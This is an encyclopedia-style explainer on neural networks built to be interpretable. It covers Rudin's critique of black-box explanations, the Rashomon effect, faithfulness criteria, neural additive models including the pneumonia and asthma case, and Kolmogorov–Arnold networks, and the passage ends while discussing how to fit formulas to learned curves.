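# Neural networks designed to be readable: what was claimed and how the claims held up

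## What it means to call a neural network readable by construction

A neural network is readable by construction if its designers present its own computation as the explanation of its outputs. Such networks are also called "inherently interpretable", "intrinsically interpretable" or "interpretable by design". Most neural networks are not built this way. Engineers train them to predict well, and explaining why a finished network gave a certain answer requires a second method. This is a problem in medicine, lending and criminal justice, where people must justify decisions to those affected, and it has become a problem for large language models too. Since about 2015, researchers have proposed many designs meant to make the second method unnecessary.

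### Networks, layers and transformers

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or a patient's age and blood pressure, and the output is a score for each possible answer. The network computes these scores in steps called layers. In an ordinary layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. For example, given the inputs 2 and 3, a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 4 computes 1 − 3 + 4 = 2 and passes on 2. If the second input rises to 6, the sum is −1 and the neuron passes on 0.

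One such step is easy to follow, but a network has a great many of them. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and a layer that takes in 1,000 numbers and gives out 1,000 already has 1,001,000 of them. A training procedure starts with random values for the parameters and adjusts them over many passes through example data to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The numbers passed from one layer to the next form the hidden representation (or hidden state) of the input. Ordinary training optimises only for a low loss, so an individual number in the hidden representation need not mean anything a person would recognise.

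Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that works on sequences. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with a list of learned numbers for each. Its layers update the list at every position, partly through attention, which mixes in information from other positions using weights computed for each input. The list that comes out of the last layer is called the hidden state h. The model also stores a list W for each token y in its vocabulary. It multiplies h and W entry by entry and adds the products to get the token's logit, a raw score. A standard formula then converts all the logits into probabilities. For example, if h = (2, −1) and W = (1.5, 1), the logit is 3 − 1 = 2. In a real model h has hundreds or thousands of entries.

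### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

A post-hoc explanation describes a trained model using a separate method applied after training. It may be a small model that imitates the large one, a heat map laid over an image, or a sentence written by a second network. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that such explanations are the wrong tool for decisions that seriously affect someone's life. She reasoned that if an explanation matched the original model, or black box, in every case, it would be equivalent to the black box, which would then be unnecessary. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust the explanation or the black box.

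A second model can agree with the original on every output and still compute its answers differently, so agreement doesn't show how the original works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so the fitted model may use race even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history. Her objection leaves open whether COMPAS is fair. As an alternative, she offers a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors; otherwise it predicts none. On records from Broward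 County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors as input.

The dilemma is strong for explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but weaker for narrower ones. For example, "Deleting this word lowers the score by 2 points" can be exactly true even though it could not replace the model. The other half of her argument also assumes that users cannot find out where an explanation fails, which is an empirical matter and may differ between methods.

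Whether an explanation is inherent depends less on when it was produced than on its place in the computation. In the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) require the readable parts to lie on the path from input to output, so that changing them changes the output. They still count a hybrid design as intrinsic when some information bypasses the readable parts, and describe such designs as giving up part of the correspondence between explanation and behaviour in return for capability. That is a generous standard, and how well the readable parts explain a hybrid model's behaviour depends heavily on how much information bypasses them.

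### Many good models, and perhaps a readable one among them

All this would matter little if readable models always predicted worse. Rudin's answer is a claim about how many good models a data set admits. The statistician Leo Breiman called the phenomenon the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Kurosawa's film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime: on many data sets, very different models make about equally many errors. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, defined the idea formally. Let L(f) be the average loss of model f on the training data and f* the best model in some class F. For a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set is

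{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }.

If the best model gets 27% of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class that gets at most 28% wrong.

To get from "many good models" to "a simple good model", we have to assume that each complicated model has a simpler one within distance δ, as a deep decision tree often has a shallower tree that behaves almost the same. Every ball of radius δ inside the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about as well as the best, then contains a simple model. A larger set has room for more non-overlapping balls, so it must contain more simple models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why the set tends to be large for records about people. Noisy outcomes make overfitting easier, so analysts choose a simpler class of models, and in a simpler class a greater share of the models comes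 close to the best. An easy check, given as a rule of thumb in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), is to run several different algorithms and see whether they perform about equally well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that they do on loan records from the credit-scoring company FICO, where seven kinds of model, including an eight-layer neural network and plain logistic regression, had accuracies between 70% and 74%.

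The claim has limits, most of which its proponents acknowledge. The claim is only that a simple model exists, and finding it can be computationally very hard. It also applies to noisy problems, such as predicting whether a borrower will default, which is partly chance. Chance plays no part in whether a photograph contains a chair, and Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that the effect may be weaker for such problems and that very complex networks dominate vision and language. A lack of noise does not always shrink the set of comparably accurate models. Nearly any method does well on the standard collection of handwritten digits, for example, because the classes lie far apart. But the set can be tiny when labels follow a complicated rule without chance. Rudin and colleagues also expect a real trade-off between simplicity and accuracy when copying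 a fixed model, because its outputs contain no noise. This includes making a readable imitation of an existing language model.

So the premise gives good reason to look for readable models of hospital or credit records, but very little reason to expect one for images or text. In 2018 Rudin pointed to image classifiers with a readable final stage that performed nearly as well as the black boxes her colleagues had derived them from. Such results may hold up, but each has to be tested directly because the theory does not predict them.

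Equally good models can rely on different inputs. In the FICO data, scrambling borrowers' external risk estimates raises the loss of boosted trees (a large sum of small decision trees) by 18%, but raises the loss of a readable additive model by 1%. Even if the additive model accurately shows how it reaches its own score, it may not accurately describe borrowers.

### Three senses of transparency, and three hard cases

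In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable as though everyone agreed on what the word meant. He distinguished three things that transparency might mean for a model. Simulatability means that a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it can be proved to converge to a unique solution.

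Linear models have the best reputation for readability, but one with 10,000 correlated inputs is hard to read. A single prediction takes 10,000 multiplications and about as many additions, which would take a person some 14 hours at five seconds a pair. Correlated inputs can also make the weights misleading. Suppose that two of the inputs are blood-pressure readings from the same minute, nearly always equal. The weight pairs (3, 0), (0, 3) and (10, −7) then give nearly identical predictions, yet someone who read the last pair would conclude that a high second reading protects the patient. Lipton's example is flu risk, whose association with vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Algorithmic transparency holds up best, but if one input exactly duplicates another, many solutions are equally good unless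 the training method adds a penalty that picks one.

A decision tree of depth 30 reaches an answer after at most 30 yes-or-no questions, each as plain as "is diastolic blood pressure over 150?", but a full tree of that depth has 2³⁰ endpoints, more than a billion. Lipton therefore allows two versions of simulatability, one based on the number of steps in a single prediction and the other on the size of the whole model. A patient could check the path to her own result in a few minutes, while an inspector who wanted to know how the tree treats women in general would have up to a billion paths to read. Rudin points out that CART, the classic program for growing trees, uses rules of thumb to select the questions and does not optimise an overall objective.

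Suppose a two-line formula computes z = 3a − b² and answers "yes" if z exceeds 1. With a = 2 and b = 1, z is 5 and the answer is yes. Anyone can simulate this in their head, but without knowing what a and b stand for, nobody can tell from the formula why the answer is yes. Lipton's definition of decomposability explicitly rules out such anonymous inputs. A short formula over a network's hidden units has the same defect. The formula alone also doesn't show how someone arrived at it, so its algorithmic transparency is unknown.

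Lipton concluded that linear models, trees and rule systems are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network may be easier to understand than a large tree. A claim of readability therefore applies to a model of a certain size with certain inputs, rather than to an architecture in general.

### Convincing and correct

Most of the neural designs expose only part of the computation, such as weights on words or a list of concepts, and the reader has to know whether that part produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew the distinction the field has used since, between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which accurately represent how the model reached its prediction. A network that learns to write explanations by copying human ones will tend to produce plausible explanations, with no guarantee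 that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst combination for a judge who reads an explanation of a reoffending score and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

Asking users does not separate explanations that are useful from those that accurately describe the model. Consider an imagined system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights because sensible-looking ones go with right answers, even though every highlight is false as a description of the model. Better user performance is worth having, but it is evidence of usefulness, not accuracy.

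Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that designs of the kind Rudin favours should face the same tests of faithfulness as post-hoc methods, since "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention, which several researchers had treated as a built-in explanation until others cast doubt on it. They want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, because every explanation simplifies and so will fail to match the model on some input. This softens Rudin's dilemma, because partial faithfulness can be good enough if someone has measured where it holds.

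### Five conditions

In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs turned these concerns into a definition with checkable parts in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They start from the variables used in an explanation, which may be input tokens or concepts inside the model. A concept consists of a quantity that the model computes with and a card that describes to people what the quantity stands for. The logit of an output token then splits into one contribution per concept plus a remainder. For example, if a model gives the word "goal" a logit of 6.0, "football" might contribute 3.5, "past tense" 0.5 and the unexplained remainder 2.0. They call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure ensures the following.

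1. Nativeness: the explained variables are part of the computation that produces the output. It fails when a separate classifier can read a noun's grammatical number off the hidden state but the model itself never uses that information.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts, before anyone runs the test, how far a change to a variable will move the logit, to within a tolerance ξ. It fails when the slope of the output for a tiny change to a word is near zero, so that the word looks unimportant, and deleting the word moves the logit by 3.
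3. Validity: the changes used in such tests are of a kind that training covered. It fails when a tester replaces a word with a row of zeros, which the model never met in training, and takes the erratic output for a measure of the word's importance.
4. Interpretation: the card correctly describes what the variable encodes. It fails when a variable with the card "sports" also carries information about gender.
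5. Coverage: the explained variables account for at least a stated fraction ζ of the prediction, and the remainder is on display. It fails when named concepts supply 0.3 of a logit of 6.0 and the remainder supplies 5.7.

In the "goal" example, the explained share is 4.0 out of 6.0, or two thirds. If the model adds up the contributions at its last step, removing "football" will lower the logit to exactly 2.5. An architecture can thus guarantee nativeness and agreement by arithmetic, but no arithmetic can guarantee that "football" is the right name for the variable or that the remainder stays small. Every number in the "sports" card's explanation, for example, may be correct while the name misleads. Madsen and colleagues accordingly group the first three conditions as causal faithfulness and the last two as semantic faithfulness.

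The definition covers only chosen queries, such as which concepts contributed to this token, and not every neuron or attention step, as the paper acknowledges. A model with billions of parameters could therefore meet all five conditions and still be practically impossible to simulate in Lipton's sense. Whoever makes the claim also picks ξ and ζ, and a loose enough tolerance and a low enough threshold make the conditions easy to meet, so readers need those two numbers to judge the claim. The definition comes from the developers of Steerling-8B, a language model designed to meet these conditions, so they have a stake in it. The conditions are still useful because each names a way of failing that someone else can look for.

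The main families of design differ in what they ask a person to read.

| Design family | What the reader reads |
|---|---|
| Additive networks | One curve per input; the heights add up to the score |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold networks | A learned curve on each connection |
| Prototype networks | Stored training examples that the new input resembles |
| Concept bottlenecks | The values of named concepts through which the prediction passes |
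| Attention, text-selecting and self-explaining networks | Which parts or features of the input counted, and how much |
| Rule-learning networks | Logical rules |
| Transformers with separable parts | The few components behind a given behaviour |
| Language models with a concept layer | Each named concept's contribution to the next token's score |

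## Adding up one curve per input: neural additive models

A generalised additive model predicts an outcome by adding up one number for each input. The statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani proposed the idea in 1986. For d inputs the model is

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fd(xd).

E[y] is the average outcome the model predicts for a case with these inputs, and b is a constant. Each f is a shape function, a curve that shows how much one input contributes at each value it can take. The link function g converts the prediction to a scale on which the contributions can sensibly be added. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, this scale is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns 10% into about −2.2 and 50% into 0. For a price, g usually leaves the prediction unchanged. If every curve is a straight line, the model is an ordinary linear model.

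Statisticians used to fit the curves mainly with splines, which join short polynomial pieces into a smooth line. A later method, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), builds each curve from a very large number of small decision trees. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) instead gave each input its own small neural network. One network receives only a patient's age, another only the blood pressure, and so on. The model adds their outputs and the constant, and training adjusts all the networks together to lower a single loss.

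Real data often contain sudden jumps, which ordinary networks tend to smooth over. To show this, Agarwal and colleagues took 100 evenly spaced input values, gave each a random probability of a "yes", and trained a network to memorise the result. The network fitted a fairly smooth line through the jagged points. They therefore designed a unit that multiplies its input by e^w instead of w. A weight of 4 then gives a slope of about 55, so a small change to the weight in training can produce a steep step. They also had to constrain these units to keep the curves from fitting noise in the data. After training, they shift each curve so that its average over the training data is zero, and add the difference to b. A positive height then means a higher score than average.

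### Why the curves are the model

Anyone with the curves can reproduce a prediction by hand. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted an additive model to records of pneumonia patients. About 10% of the patients had died, which corresponds to a starting score of about −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the contributions of the other inputs add up to zero, the patient's score is −0.85, which corresponds to a probability of death of about 30%.

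The model uses only these heights, so nativeness holds exactly. Agreement also holds exactly, with a tolerance ξ of zero, because changing one input moves the score by the difference between two heights on its curve, whatever the other inputs are. Coverage is complete because the sum has no unexplained remainder. Some user studies have found that people may still misread an exact plot. These guarantees apply to the score, not the probability. Adding one point to the score raises the probability from 10% to 23% for one patient and from 50% to 73% for another.

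The two remaining conditions depend on the data. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, the code for "not measured or assumed normal", and nobody has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The curve still has a height at 80, but no data there supports it, so a test that changes someone's heart rate to 80 would violate validity. The name "heart rate" also misdescribes the variable, since for most patients it records only that no rate was written down. Caruana and colleagues noticed this because the curve looked odd. Agarwal and colleagues shade the background of each plot by the amount of data at each value, which warns the reader about the first problem. They mention the second in a footnote, which says that an additive model is interpretable only if its inputs are.

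### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known success of additive models began with a large American project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model of the log-odds. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived; random guessing gives 0.5. But a rule-learning program, a different kind of readable model, had meanwhile produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

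The rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A system that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had kept these patients alive. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew ways to repair it, but they could not tell what other such patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression for the planned trial.

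Two decades later Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to the records of 14,199 patients, with 46 inputs each. The asthma term again lowered the risk. An expert can set that term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without retraining the model. The plots also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The 1990s project had not noticed these two patterns. The model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression, so being readable did not make it less accurate than these methods. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, which would make them as accurate as the additive model or slightly better.

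This is good evidence that exact curves help people find dangerous patterns, but the rule learner found the asthma pattern first, so the evidence supports readable models generally. Someone with medical knowledge also had to recognise the pattern as a danger, because nothing in the curve distinguishes it from a true protective effect. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) points out that the unedited model is right for a health insurer predicting who will die under current care, and needs repair only before it guides treatment. Deleting the asthma term may not fully repair the model, because wheezing is another of the 46 inputs, and its term will still lower the score if it carries some of the same information. The study used only past records, and the team did not try the edited model on patients.

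### Inputs that rise and fall together

Linear models with nearly duplicate inputs have no unique weights, as the example of the two blood-pressure readings showed, and additive models inherit the problem. Suppose x1 and x2 are almost equal throughout the training data, and compare three models:

- 2·x1 + 0·x2
- 0·x1 + 2·x2
- 5·x1 − 3·x2

For a patient with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.02, the three models predict 2.00, 2.04 and 1.94. Test data of the same kind would hardly distinguish them, but the curve for x2 is flat in the first model, rises in the second and falls in the third. If x2 goes up to 2 while x1 stays at 1, the models predict 2, 4 and −1.

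Each answer is correct for the model that produced it, so nativeness and agreement still hold. But validity fails, because the training data contain no patient whose x2 rose without x1 also rising.

Statisticians call the general problem concurvity. A data set has perfect concurvity, for a given class of curves, if the class contains functions g1, ..., gd and there is a constant c, not all of them zero, such that

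c + g1(x1) + ... + gd(xd) = 0

for every row of the data. Anyone can then add this sum, or any multiple of it, to a fitted model without altering a single prediction on those rows, although the curves change shape. In the example above, if the two inputs are exactly equal, x1 − x2 is always zero, and adding it three times turns the first model into the third.

Ordinary correlation checks can miss cases where a curve for one input can reproduce another input. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which x1 is a random number spread symmetrically around zero, x2 is its absolute value, and the outcome equals x2. The two inputs have no linear correlation, but a V-shaped curve for x1 reproduces x2 perfectly, so a model can use either input or any mixture of both. In their experiment, the two curves learned by a neural additive model had a correlation of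 0.92.

Their remedy is a penalty added to the loss. It is the absolute correlation between the outputs of two inputs' curves, averaged over all pairs of inputs. With three inputs and correlations of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.2, the penalty is 0.4. A setting λ controls its weight. In the V-shape experiment, the penalty brought the correlation from 0.92 to −0.03 and reduced accuracy very little.

The penalty reduced accuracy more on real data. Siems and colleagues trained 60 models with the penalty and 60 without it on records of California house prices, each from a different random start. The penalty lowered their concurvity measure from around 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the average error from about 0.58 to 0.64, or 10%. But the importance of each input varied much less from model to model with the penalty. Without it, the curves for the number of households and for population largely cancelled each other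 out. Both inputs contributed little once the penalty was added.

The cleaner set of curves is still only one of the possible sets. When Siems and colleagues made x1 and x2 identical, the penalty made the model rely on one of them, and which one depended on the random start. When the correlation was 0.9 and only x1 affected the outcome, the model chose x1 more often than x2, but not every time. The data do not contain enough information to determine which input matters, and no penalty can add it. Caruana and colleagues similarly warn that adding or removing an input and retraining will change some of the other curves in their own plots. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) lists several such ambiguities and urges restraint in calling these models suitable for safety-critical use.

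### Equal accuracy, different curves

The training algorithm affects the curves even when the data and inputs are the same. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted additive models to ten data sets using several algorithms. The four best kinds of model had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866. On the Broward County records of reoffending, a spline model showed a strong effect of race, while a tree-based model with almost the same AUC showed practically none.

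The difference comes from how the algorithms divide up shared information. The tree-based model in question grows each new tree on whichever input reduces the error most. Strong inputs that correlate with race absorb its effect early, leaving little for race itself. The ordinary EBM works through all the inputs in turn and gives race a visible curve. An auditor who saw only the first model might conclude that race played no part. Such models may also predict less accurately for small groups. On census records used to predict income, the first model's loss was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall but 19% higher for the smallest racial group, though that group had only 271 people.

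The smoothness of a model's curves also affects how well they reflect the data. In intensive-care records, staff rarely measured how well the healthier patients' lungs passed oxygen into the blood, and the missing values were filled in with the average, 332. The EBM's curve drops sharply at exactly 332, which exposes the artefact. The spline cannot bend that fast, so it spreads the drop over a wide range and underestimates the risk of real patients with nearby values. But tree-based models like the EBM can also draw jumps that aren't real, as they did when Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from smooth curves. A jump in one model's plot may therefore come from the data or from the algorithm, so it is sensible to fit several kinds of additive model and distrust any shape that appears in only one.

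This is the Rashomon effect again, now among readable models, which can be equally accurate and still disagree.

### Adding pairs of inputs

Some effects depend on two inputs together. In the pneumonia data, risk rises with age for patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest. An age curve plus a cancer term cannot reproduce this, because the sum applies the same age curve to both groups. The usual extension adds pairwise terms fij(xi, xj), which a reader can view as heat maps with one input on each axis.

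A model with d inputs has d(d − 1)/2 possible pairs of inputs, so the 46 pneumonia inputs have 1,035. Caruana and colleagues first fitted the single curves, then ranked the pairs by how much of the remaining error each explained, and kept the top ten. That left 56 terms, few enough for a doctor to look through. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the model had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms. Its AUC of 0.783 matched that of boosted trees, but it had too many plots to read, so the researchers showed the six largest contributions for each of three patients. In Lipton's terms, a person can still follow a single prediction but not the whole model.

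Pairwise terms also make each input's effect harder to read. The effect now depends on the values of the input's partners, so a reader has to consult its own curve and every heat map in which it occurs. A heat map can also contain part of an input's individual effect. For example, a pairwise term equal to x1·x2 + 3·x1 contains a slope of 3 that is missing from the curve for x1. Heat maps have large areas with no data, too. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, fitted a model with pairwise terms to data on football players and found pronounced structure in the map of height against release clause where there were no players.

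### Pixels and words

Additive models fail when meaning lies in combinations of inputs. Take two neighbouring pixels, each black or white, and call the pair an edge if they differ. An additive model gives the pair the score b + f1(first pixel) + f2(second pixel), which must be positive for black-white and white-black and negative for black-black and white-white. But the two edge scores and the two non-edge scores have the same sum, 2b + f1(black) + f1(white) + f2(black) + f2(white), which cannot be both positive and negative.

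The same problem arises with words. If "good" contributes +2 and "bad" −2, then "not" must contribute less than −2 to make "not good" negative and more than +2 to make "not bad" positive, and no single number can do both. A pairwise term would solve this case, but the meaning of a sentence can depend on many words together.

Images have too many pairs of inputs for this approach. A greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs and about 1.26 billion pairs, so a reader who spent one second on each heat map would need about 40 years. The individual terms would also be meaningless to the reader. A curve for the brightness of pixel 20,417 would be an exact part of the computation, but it wouldn't help a doctor understand why the scan looks abnormal.

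### What additivity costs in accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues compared their models with EBMs, XGBoost (a widely used program for boosted trees) and ordinary neural networks. Higher numbers are better for the first two data sets, and lower numbers are better for the last two.

| Model | Intensive-care deaths (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | California house prices (error) | FICO credit scores (error) |
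|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

The neural additive model is as accurate as an ordinary network at predicting fraud and slightly less accurate at predicting intensive-care deaths. On house prices, its error is 14% higher. Location probably explains much of this gap. The model has one curve for longitude and one for latitude, so a rise at San Francisco's longitude also raises the predicted price of every other house at that longitude, whatever its latitude.

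Newer comparisons have found similar results. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed published comparisons and found that neither method consistently did better, though neural networks tended to lead on data sets that were larger or had more inputs. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports scores on survey records of heart disease of 0.8430 for both an EBM and XGBoost, 0.8432 for an ordinary network and 0.8440 for TabICL, a large pretrained transformer for tables. The EBM made predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL needed 19 minutes of computation on a graphics processor.

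The EBM's disadvantage is clearer on *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that covers many kinds of table and tunes every method extensively. It ranks methods by Elo rating, as in chess. The EBM's rating was 1292, against 1446 for XGBoost, 1532 for the boosted-tree program LightGBM and 1569 for RealMLP, an ordinary kind of network with carefully chosen settings. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 240 points means that LightGBM would beat the EBM on about four data sets in five. The rating mainly reflects how often a method wins, not by how much, so methods this far apart could still perform almost equally on many medical tables.

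Pairwise terms make up part of the difference. Dimitriadis and colleagues ran an additive model with all pairs on 300 data sets, and it came 11th of 29 methods at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at predicting classes. Versions without pairs did worse on the data sets they tried. On 22 data sets, they also tested their model and LightGBM on cases from a region that the training data left out. The additive model's R², the share of the variation that a model explains, fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of them. Its average advantage was 0.25, but two data sets account for more than 60% of the total advantage, and the median is about 0.12.

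## Learned curves on every connection: Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

An additive model can represent a combination of inputs only if someone gives it a term for that combination. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) forms combinations on its own. It adds up curves, applies another curve to the sum, and may repeat this over several layers. For example, a KAN can classify the two neighbouring pixels that no additive model could. With black as 0 and white as 1, one curve leaves the first pixel's value unchanged, another negates the second's, and a third squares the sum. The result is 1 if the pixels differ and 0 if they match, and three plots show the whole computation. Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed these networks in *KAN* (2024) as an alternative to ordinary ones and claimed that they were more accurate and easier to read on small scientific problems.

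### The theorem and the dispute over it

The name comes from a theorem that the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold established in the 1950s. By this theorem, every continuous function f of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, equals a sum of 2n + 1 terms:

f(x1, ..., xn) = Σq Φq( φq,1(x1) + φq,2(x2) + ... + φq,n(xn) ), with q running from 1 to 2n + 1.

Every Φ and every φ is a continuous function of a single number. With two inputs there are five terms, which contain ten inner functions φ and five outer functions Φ. Each inner sum has the form of an additive model, and an outer function then transforms that sum. So addition is the only operation needed to combine the inputs.

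The theorem's inner functions can be extremely irregular, with jagged detail at every scale. Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio argued in 1989 that this made the theorem irrelevant to neural networks, because no training procedure could be expected to learn such functions. In 1991 Věra Kůrková replied that a network only needs to approximate a function, and that sums of ordinary neurons can approximate the irregular functions as closely as one likes. Her reply helps with accuracy but not with readability, since nobody could describe such jagged curves in words.

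Liu and colleagues drop the theorem's fixed form, allowing any number of layers and units but requiring smooth curves. They expect most functions in science to have a smooth structure built from a few simple steps. For example, three layers of smooth curves can represent exp(sin(x1² + x2²) + sin(x3² + x4²)), but the theorem's two layers may not be able to if the curves must be smooth. Liu and colleagues know of no extension of the theorem to deeper networks. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, a critical assessment last revised in September 2025, Hou, Ji and colleagues (2024) object that the theorem does not cover a network with smooth curves and an arbitrary number of units. This is correct, so the theorem does not guarantee that a small, readable KAN exists for a given problem.

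### How a KAN computes

A KAN replaces the weight on each connection with a learned function, called an edge function, and its units only add up what they receive. Each edge function has the form

φ(x) = w_b · x/(1 + e^(−x)) + w_s · spline(x).

The first part is a fixed smooth curve that helps training. The spline is a weighted sum of small bumps, each zero outside a short stretch of the axis. If the axis has G intervals and the pieces are cubic, there are G + 3 bumps. Training adjusts their weights as well as w_b and w_s.

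Liu and colleagues describe a network by the number of units in each layer. A [2, 5, 1] KAN has two inputs, five hidden units and one output, so it has 10 + 5 = 15 edge functions. An analyst can refine a trained network by fitting splines with more intervals to its existing curves and continuing to train, but too many intervals lead to overfitting. With 1,000 training examples, the test error of a [2, 5, 1] network was lowest at about 50 intervals, close to the point where the network had as many parameters as examples.

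### Reading a formula off the network

Liu and colleagues demonstrate their reading procedure on data generated from f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²). The formula needs three edge functions: a sine for x, a square for y, and an exponential for their sum. An analyst who has the data but not the formula would take these steps.

1. Train a larger network than necessary, here [2, 5, 1], with a penalty on its edge functions. The size of an edge function is its average absolute output over the data. The penalty adds up the sizes and also the entropy of their shares, −Σ s·ln(s), where s is an edge function's share of its layer's total size. Four edge functions of size 1 have the same total as one of size 4 and three of size 0, but the entropy is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in the first case and 0 in the second. The entropy term therefore favours networks that use few edges.
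2. Delete every hidden unit unless its largest incoming and its largest outgoing edge function both have a size above 0.01. Four of the five hidden units disappear, which leaves a [2, 1, 1] network with three edge functions.
3. Name the curves. The analyst looks at the three plots and recognises a sine, a parabola and an exponential, or asks the software for candidates. A learned curve may be a stretched or shifted version of a familiar one, so the software fits constants a, b, c and d in c·f(ax + b) + d.
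4. Train the constants further. If the error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, the names are right.
5. Combine the named functions. The software prints 1.0·exp(1.0·y² + 1.0·sin(3.14x)), which is the original formula.

For x = 0.5 and y = 1, the sine gives 1, the square gives 1, and the exponential of their sum is about 7.39. A reader can do this from the plots, so the pruned network is simulatable in Lipton's sense. The curves are the computation, so the network has nativeness and full coverage, and agreement is exact for a reader who follows a change through to the output. Unlike in an additive model, however, a single curve doesn't show its input's effect on the output, because that effect also depends on the other input. Raising x from 0 to 0.5 adds 1 to the sum, which raises the output from 1 to 2.72 if y is 0 and from 2.72 to 7.39 if y is 1.

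The third step also replaces the trained curves with new ones. If the analyst then uses the formula as the model, the formula is its own explanation. If the original network stays in use, the formula is a post-hoc explanation, and its faithfulness depends on how closely the named functions fit the trained curves.

A network may also compute a familiar function in an unfamiliar way. A KAN trained to multiply x by y kept two hidden units with linear and quadratic curves. It was using the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²), so a reader has to do the algebra to see that the plots describe a product. In special relativity, two velocities u and v combine to (u + v)/(1 + uv). Liu and colleagues needed five layers to build this formula by hand, but pruning produced a KAN with only two. They explain this by the rapidity trick from physics, which applies the inverse hyperbolic tangent to each velocity,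 adds the results, and applies the hyperbolic tangent to the sum. With u = v = 0.5, the sum is 1.10 and the answer is 0.8. A reader who did not know about rapidity might learn something from such a network or see two unfamiliar curves. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that very compact networks can be harder to interpret.

### When several formulas fit one curve

Matching a learned curve to a named function is the least reliable step. Between −0.5 and 0.5, cos(x) and 1 − x²/2 never differ by more than 0.003, so they are hard to tell apart using data from that range. At x = 3, cos(x) is −0.99 and 1 − x²/2 is −3.5. An analyst who picks the wrong function gets a formula that fits the data but fails outside their range.

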